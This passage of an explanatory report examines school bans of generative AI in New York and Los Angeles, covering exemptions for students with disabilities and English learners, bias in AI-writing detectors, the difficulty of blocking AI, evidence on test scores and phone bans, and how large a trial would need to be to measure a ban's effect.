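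Adaptive software can give struggling students suitable exercises, but these students tend to do fewer of them and to learn more slowly. The evidence is most encouraging where an adult provides the extra support they need. That weakens the case for using AI as a cheap substitute for staff in poorer schools, where the budget pressure to do so is greatest.

### Students with disabilities

Federal law limits school AI bans. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a student who qualifies for special education has an individualized education program (IEP), a plan written by school staff and parents. They must consider whether the student needs assistive technology. If the plan calls for a device or software, the district must provide it for free and let the student use it at home if the student needs it there to benefit from school.

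Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers more students. It forbids schools that receive federal money from discriminating against anyone with an impairment that substantially limits a major activity such as reading, concentrating or walking. A student who doesn't need special teaching but needs, for example, extra time or text read aloud can get a 504 plan. The Americans with Disabilities Act also requires public schools to communicate as effectively with disabled students as with others.

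These laws protect a student's access to education, not to a particular product, so a district can usually replace a program that contains generative AI with one that doesn't if the replacement meets the student's needs. It can't take the program away just because of a general rule. This applies in Los Angeles too, even though the district's September announcement listed no exemptions.

Under New York's exemption, New York City Public Schools lets each student's IEP or 504 team decide what technology the student needs. Ailish Brady, the mayor's senior adviser for education, gave the example of students with severe cerebral palsy who type with eye movements that a camera tracks. Some write whole papers this way, according to the NYC Mayor's Office.

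Brady's example of eye-tracking shows why a student might need more than 45 minutes of screen time. But a camera that follows a student's gaze doesn't have to generate anything, so the exemption from the AI ban matters more for software that describes a diagram to a blind student or rewrites a science text in simpler sentences for a student with a reading disability. Those programs produce new text, so without an exemption New York's rule would forbid them through eighth grade.

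Some cases will be hard even when the student has a plan. A student who can't hold a pen may need software that turns speech into text, and newer versions can also fix grammar and reorganize paragraphs. That may be fine in a lesson on the causes of the Civil War, but in a lesson on organizing an essay, the software does the work the student is supposed to be learning to do. The team writing the plan has to decide which features the student needs, but a vendor may not offer them separately.

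Students without an IEP or a 504 plan are the most likely to lose a useful tool. When a reporter asked whether a tool had to be in a student's IEP or whether teachers had some discretion, Brady replied that it could also be in a 504 plan, and that staff could discuss other tools with the school's IEP coordinator. The written policy is a little more generous. It lets students with disabilities keep "other necessary tools" and mentions that some communication technology provides important support even though the law doesn't require it.

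None of this helps a child whose disability nobody has identified. For example, a fourth grader with undiagnosed dyslexia might have been using an AI program that listened to her read. After a parent consents, the federal timetable, which states can vary, gives a district 60 days to evaluate the child and, once it finds her eligible, another 30 days to hold a meeting on her plan. If her parents consent on 1 October, she may not have a plan until the end of December, nearly four months into the school year.

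Her parents also have to know that they can ask. Families who understand the system, or can pay for a private evaluation, often get a plan sooner. Like optional tutoring, an exemption that depends on formal plans therefore works best for families who are good at getting services. Districts could reduce this disadvantage for other families by letting a teacher or reading specialist approve a tool for a fixed period during the evaluation.

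Such a child may not be losing something valuable. The AI reading trials couldn't test whether the program taught reading, and a specialist working with her in a small group might well help her more. The ban harms her if the school removes the program without replacing it.

### English learners

Students who are still learning English also have legal protection under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act and the Equal Educational Opportunities Act, which require schools to help them overcome language barriers and take part in lessons. But federal law doesn't require an individual plan like an IEP for each of them, so no document lists the software a particular student must have.

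New York says that English learners will keep access to necessary tools. Brady gave the example of "Hello!", an app the district created and approved to translate between students and teachers and between teachers and parents. Samuels added that students could use assistive technology that helps them communicate with their parents.

Translation is easiest to justify when English isn't the subject. A seventh grader who arrived from Ecuador in August can learn about photosynthesis in September if someone translates the worksheet. In an English lesson, a student who has software translate every paragraph misses the practice they most need. The city's wording leaves schools to decide what is "necessary", so without a written plan, one school could allow translation and another could refuse it to a student with the same level of English.

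### False accusations by AI detectors

English learners also risk having their own writing mistaken for AI output. Some schools run students' work through AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI because language models tend to produce likely words. But people with a limited vocabulary also use common words and simple sentences.

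In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written but made very few mistakes on the eighth graders' essays. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share labeled as AI-written fell to about 12 percent.

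The two sets of essays came from different exams, so language background wasn't the only difference between them, and vendors have changed their detectors since 2023. *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment* (Jiang et al., 2024) found no bias against non-native speakers in detectors built using essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. But the researchers knew exactly which exam questions the essays answered and had many examples to work from, advantages that a teacher checking homework on any topic, by students of any age, doesn't have.

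Even a low error rate in an AI detector produces many false accusations. Suppose a school's 1,000 students each hand in 20 pieces of writing a year, all their own work, and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the writing by the 900 fluent English speakers and 5 percent of the writing by the 100 English learners. Each year it would wrongly flag 180 pieces by the fluent speakers and 100 by the English learners.

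| | Pieces of writing | False flags | False flags per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent speakers | 18,000 | 180 | 0.2 |
| English learners | 2,000 | 100 | 1 |

In this hypothetical school, where nobody cheats, the average English learner is flagged once a year and the average fluent speaker once every five years. If the school treats a flag as proof of cheating, English learners will receive most of their punishments only because they are not yet fluent.

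A ban could make this worse, because teachers have more reason to check for AI when any use breaks the rules. Teachers can avoid relying on detectors by having students write in class or explain their drafts. But timed writing disadvantages students who are slow in English or can't write by hand, so the students whom detectors are most likely to accuse may also need extra time.

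## Whether a ban changes what students do and learn

Nobody appears to have published a study of how a school AI ban affects students' AI use, cheating or test scores. The bans of 2022 and 2023 would have been hard to learn from even if someone had studied them. New York's first block covered one website for about four months, when few students regularly used AI. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) reports that even at Middlebury College, fewer than 10 percent of students had used AI for academic work before spring 2023.

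### Whether students obey

In one recent survey of American teenagers, using AI for schoolwork was as common at schools with bans as at schools without them. Schools may be more likely to ban AI if their students already use it heavily, which could hide a real effect. But if bans cut use sharply, the survey would probably have shown some difference.

Students' stated intentions look more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes asked Middlebury students how likely they would be to use AI under different rules, and the reported likelihood was 39 percentage points lower under an explicit ban than with no restrictions. But these were college students predicting their own behavior, and a rule is harder to obey late at night with an essay due. In their later experiment on learning, Contractor and Reyes put two proctors in each computer lab, with seating charts for recording who broke the rules, rather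 than rely on students' word. A teacher with 28 ninth graders has no proctors to help in class, and no one monitors the work students do at home.

In 2025, Gallup found that 47 percent of students had avoided using AI for schoolwork because they weren't sure it was allowed. Gallup's *Voices of Gen Z* (2025) found that students at schools with clear AI policies were more likely to use AI regularly, perhaps because many of those policies permit some use. According to the Walton Family Foundation's *Guiding Gen Z Through The Age of AI*, 41 percent of students believe that most of their classmates use AI when they aren't supposed to. A ban may therefore affect cautious students most, who probably weren't copying answers.

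### Why blocking is hard

Search engines are now one of the biggest gaps in a block. Common Sense Media tried the AI features built into Google Search on 180 homework assignments, and they completed every one. Google gives administrators no setting to turn these features off. Los Angeles first told students not to interact with the AI summaries, but as Klein points out, students can't easily "unsee" an answer. The district has since reportedly turned to another company's app to block the summaries, Merod (2026) writes in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*

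In early November, Google announced that it would offer schools Search only in a bundle with its AI tools. Search, Gemini and Google's other AI tools for schools will stay off until an administrator opts in, so a school that rejects the AI could lose Search too (Kanchwala, *Google Introduces Big Change For Students*). Google says it is trying to give schools more control over its tools (Jiang, 2026, *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*).

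Mayor Mamdani was among the critics who accused the company of pressuring schools to use AI, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools*. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles board's AI committee, called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". Los Angeles was still reviewing it when Yu (2026) wrote *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*

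A district that refuses Google's terms could switch to another search engine, if it can find one without AI answers, or have students work from a list of sites that a librarian has chosen. The list would block AI more reliably, but students would get less practice at searching, and some of the listed sites may still publish unlabeled AI-written text.

Vendors can also unintentionally undo a block by adding an AI feature in a routine update. Gould (2026) reports in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that Chancellor Samuels acknowledged New York's schools might have AI tools beyond the 38 products on the city's list. Samuels said vendors "absolutely must communicate" such changes to the district. The city therefore depends on vendors to report these changes, unless its staff recheck every product after every update.

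Kelly Clancy, the New York parent campaigner, calls it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try to ban AI because it is in everything. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. New York's rule gives vendors a reason to do so, since the city will drop any product whose AI it can't switch off. Google's announcement suggests that a company may resist if schools find its product hard to replace.

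Most children who use AI do so on their own devices, so even a perfect block on school equipment would have little effect on their homework. Martin, a school administrator or teacher, says in Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) that nearly all his students can already reach Gemini on their smartphones. In New York, state law bans personal phones during the school day, so they are a smaller problem then than after school.

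### Enforcement in the first term

New York relies mainly on school staff to carry out the rule, while the district screens software before schools can buy it. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, objected that this could leave teachers to figure out afterward whether a program was allowed, and he wanted the city to "start at the source".

Education officials have said that students who cheat with AI should face the same consequences as those who plagiarize, which range from a meeting with parents to suspension. Samuels promised to develop clearer "detection mechanisms" with schools. AI detectors make mistakes, and it isn't clear how using them fits with the city's rule that staff may not use AI for grading or monitoring behavior.

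The first reports from New York's classrooms are mostly about teachers. Students told Gould (2026), in *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms*, that staff were using AI for slideshows, quizzes, posters and school emails. One described health class slides on pregnancy with captions that were "genuine gibberish". At another school, students signed a note objecting to a large AI-generated picture of their hawk mascot, and the school eventually took it down.

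None of these examples seems to break the rule, which lets teachers use AI to prepare lessons. But they show that students under a ban still see AI's mistakes, and that some resent having stricter rules than their teachers. Officials said they would look into any allegation that teachers had exceeded the limits. By 8 October, the high school pilots had not started.

Los Angeles relies more on software. Besides blocking AI sites, its Lightspeed filter can record how long students use each app "to the second", the district's interim chief information officer told Dale. He said families, teachers and the school board would eventually be able to see these records. If the district kept records from before September, it could check how much the block reduced AI use on its own devices. But the filter can't record what students do on their phones, so a fall to zero on school laptops could mean that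 students had stopped using AI or had switched to other devices.

### Where students use ChatGPT more

If ordinary AI use were doing great damage to American students, test scores might be falling in the places with most of it. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) looks for this pattern in three steps:

1. It measures how much ChatGPT activity in each state or metropolitan area rose during the school year compared with the summer of 2023 or 2024. A larger rise suggests more use for schoolwork.
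2. It matches these figures to results from college entrance exams and dozens of state tests, which students take without AI.
3. It asks whether places with more school-related use did better or worse than usual, allowing for nationwide changes from year to year.

The study found no meaningful effect on high school scores in any subject, or among high, middle or low scorers. As a check, the researcher ran a similar comparison for grades 3 to 8, where few students were likely to be using ChatGPT, and again found almost no effect. An effect in those grades would have suggested that places with heavy ChatGPT use were recovering from the pandemic at a different speed than other places.

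This is the best evidence that AI had not yet caused a large fall in American scores, but it can't rule out serious harm to some students. If heavy copying lowers a student's score by 0.7 SD, and 25 percent of students copy heavily in one city and 20 percent in another, the first city's average would be only 0.035 SD lower. The seasonal measure also includes college students, and it measures the share of ChatGPT activity that is for school, not the number of hours.

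The method stopped working in 2025, when personal use of ChatGPT had grown so much that the summer dip disappeared. Far more students use AI now than in 2024. But if large regional differences in total use had no visible effect on average scores, a ban that removes only school-day use probably won't change scores dramatically.

### What phone bans changed

School phone bans are the closest policy to an AI ban that researchers have measured. In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (2025), Figlio and Özek studied a large Florida district that banned phones in 2023. Every school had the ban, so the study compared schools where students had used phones heavily with those where students had used them less. By the second year, scores had risen about one percentile point more in the heavy-use schools. Unexcused absences also fell, which may account for much of the gain.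 Suspensions rose in the first year, especially among Black students, before starting to fall.

A randomized trial found a somewhat larger benefit, though among older students. *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance* (Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen, 2025) covers nearly 17,000 students at ten colleges in India. Requiring students to hand in their phones before class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations, with the largest gains among weaker students.

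Neither result shows what happens after school. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use* (Goodyear and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,227 students aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools. Students at schools with strict rules spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school hours, but no less time on them overall, and their wellbeing was no better. The study was observational, so other differences between the schools may have affected the results.

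A ban on AI at school may achieve less than a phone ban, unless teachers also move important writing and problem sets into class. A phone mainly harms learning in class by distracting its owner and the students nearby, so taking it away for six hours fixes most of that problem even if the student scrolls all evening. A chatbot can do much of its harm in the evening, when students use it to do their homework. An AI ban can also remove a useful tutor, whereas phones had little teaching value.

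The Florida results are still a reason for caution about timing and discipline, because the extra suspensions appeared in the first year and the higher scores came later. If New York had judged a similar ban after one year, it would have missed the higher scores.

### A simple model of a ban's effect

A ban's effect on learning depends on what students stop doing, what they do in its place, and how much AI use moves home. With each hour's learning measured in SD, the average effect over a year is

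net effect = *s*(*r* − *e*) + *kh*.

Here *s* is how many hours of AI use at school the ban removes, *e* is what students learned in each of those hours, and *r* is what they learn in each hour of whatever replaces the AI use. The ban also moves *k* hours of use home, where students learn *h* per hour. If they mostly copy answers at home, *h* is negative.

Suppose a ban removes 30 hours of classroom AI use (50 minutes a week for 36 weeks) and moves 5 hours of use home, where each hour of copying lowers achievement by 0.002 standard deviations. These values are invented to illustrate which quantities matter.

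| AI use at school (*e*) | Replacement (*r*) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guided practice, 0.002 | Ordinary worksheet, 0.001 | −0.04 SD |
| Copying answers, −0.002 | Ordinary worksheet, 0.001 | +0.08 SD |
| Guided practice, 0.002 | Well-matched exercises, 0.005 | +0.08 SD |

In the first row, students lose 0.03 SD at school and another 0.01 SD at home. In the second, they gain 0.09 SD at school and lose the same 0.01 SD at home, for a net gain of 0.08 SD. If students split the hours at school between guided practice and copying, and worksheets replaced both, the ban would raise average scores whenever copying took up more than a third of that time.

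The third row shows that what replaces the AI can matter as much as the AI itself. In the American records, an hour on Khan Academy was associated with a gain of about 0.005 SD, so students could learn more if their school banned a decent AI tutor and replaced it with well-matched exercises. Even if the tutor wasn't very good, they could learn less if the school filled the time with whatever material it had on hand.

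For young children, 30 hours is probably far too high an estimate. In the trial of an AI reading program during the school day, children without a helper averaged about 5 minutes a week, or 3 hours over a school year. If a ban removed those 3 hours of guided practice and moved half an hour home, the loss in the first row would fall from 0.04 to 0.004 SD, which is too small for a school to detect and little reason for parents to worry.

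The number of hours that move home is the hardest value to guess. It should include only the use that the ban causes, not homework a student would have copied anyway. Samuels said New York's phone ban had started conversations with parents about managing children at home. If the AI ban led families to prevent 5 hours of copying, the number would be negative, and the second term would become a gain of 0.01 SD.

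There is also no reliable figure for the harm per hour at home. The Chinese homework records suggest a large loss, but the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* cautions that other events, such as parents moving away for work, may have both pushed students toward AI and hurt their grades. The model also leaves out everything that tests don't measure, such as whether students learn to question a chatbot or spend more time talking to classmates.

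### What one-year moratoriums can teach

When New York announced its moratorium, Samuels promised "real monitoring built in from day one". But results for the younger grades will be hard to interpret, because the rule covers every school at once.

Comparing eighth graders, who are under the ban, with ninth graders, who aren't, won't show the ban's effect. Ninth graders have had another year of schooling, and most have just changed schools. Most also have no AI tool to use in class, so the two grades differ much less in practice than they do under the policy. The comparison isn't possible in Los Angeles, because its block covers every grade.

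Comparing a whole district with others is better, but with only one district, it is hard to separate the ban's effect from that of other changes there. If New York's scores rose by 0.04 standard deviations more than those of similar cities, the cause could be the AI ban, the new screen-time limits, a new reading curriculum or a change in which families moved to the city. Testing 600,000 children makes the city's average very precise, but it doesn't make any of these explanations less likely.

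When Italy suddenly blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers before and after the block, using those in other European countries as a comparison group. For a short time, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less routine work done. An earlier version of the paper also found a jump in the use of tools for getting around the block. Programmers at work aren't students, but the result shows that a ban can affect novices and experts in opposite ways.

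School researchers could use a similar design with dozens of districts that ban AI and dozens that don't. Maryland has too few districts for this, only 24, although they give the same state tests and were all writing AI policies this fall. Each district also chose its own policy, so if Frederick's scores rise after its ban, the rise could be due to other changes made by the parents and teachers who demanded the ban.

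A year is enough to learn how a ban works in practice. The districts could count how many vendors agree to switch off their AI, how often students try to open blocked sites, and how many exemption requests they receive and grant. Given what happened in Florida, they should also publish how many students they punish for using AI, broken down by race, disability and English fluency. Anonymous surveys could track home use, though it is too late for either city to ask the questions it should have asked in August.

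### How large a trial would have to be

A randomized trial could separate the ban's effects from other influences. If New York relaxes its rule next year, for example, it could hold a lottery among the middle schools that want approved AI tutors, allowing them in half of those schools first and in the rest a year later. Teachers tend to accept this kind of delay. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), every instructor in the comparison group chose to introduce their own AI project the following term.

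The number of schools matters far more than the number of students. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With half the schools in each group, the smallest effect that meets this standard is about

2.8 × √(4 × (*B*/*J* + *W*/*Jn*)),

where *J* is the number of schools and *n* is the number of students tested in each. *B* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools and *W* is the share within them.

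If a trial has 100 schools with 100 students each, and 15 percent of the variation lies between schools, then *B* is 0.15, *W* is 0.85, and the formula gives 0.22 SD. A trial with 10,000 students could therefore easily miss any plausible effect of a ban.

Adjusting for students' earlier scores helps a great deal, because much of the variation existed before the trial began. If those scores explain 80 percent of the variation between schools and half of the variation within them, *B* falls to 0.03 and *W* to 0.425.

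| Schools, with 100 students each | Adjusted for earlier scores? | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 0.22 SD |
| 100 | Yes | 0.10 SD |
| 220 | Yes | 0.07 SD |
| 1,200 | Yes | 0.03 SD |

Testing 200 students instead of 100 in each of the 100 schools would barely improve the result in the second row. The Khanmigo program had an effect of about 0.07 SD in a year, and a trial would need about 220 schools to detect a similar effect. The effect in Florida was about one percentile point, which is closer to 0.03 SD.

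Students must also be unable to use AI on the test. The 19-university trial counted a course's exam scores only if the instructor could verifiably stop students from using AI; a rule in the syllabus wasn't enough. The researchers had not planned this requirement but added it after discovering that students might be using AI on the tests meant to measure their learning. State exams are a convenient choice for schools because staff already supervise them.

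New York's high school pilots could include enough students for a useful trial. The cap of 50,000 students would allow about 330 schools if each enrolled five classes of 30, or about 67 schools for each of the five programs. Comparing 67 schools using one program with 67 using none could detect an effect as small as about 0.09 standard deviations. New York City Public Schools would have to choose the schools by lottery instead of case by case for its limited evaluation plan to meet that standard.

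The pilots are also too short, and give students too little practice each week, to show an effect by the city's own deadline. Even if the math pilot had begun in mid-October, students using Edia for 20 minutes a week would have had about 7 hours of practice by the time the advisory coalition reports in April. At the rate of gain in the Khan Academy records, that corresponds to a gain of about 0.03 SD. Detecting it would take about 1,200 schools, more than twice the number of high schools in the city. A short supervised test on the topics students practiced would be more likely to show an effect by April, and the city could give the same students the state exam at the end of a full year.
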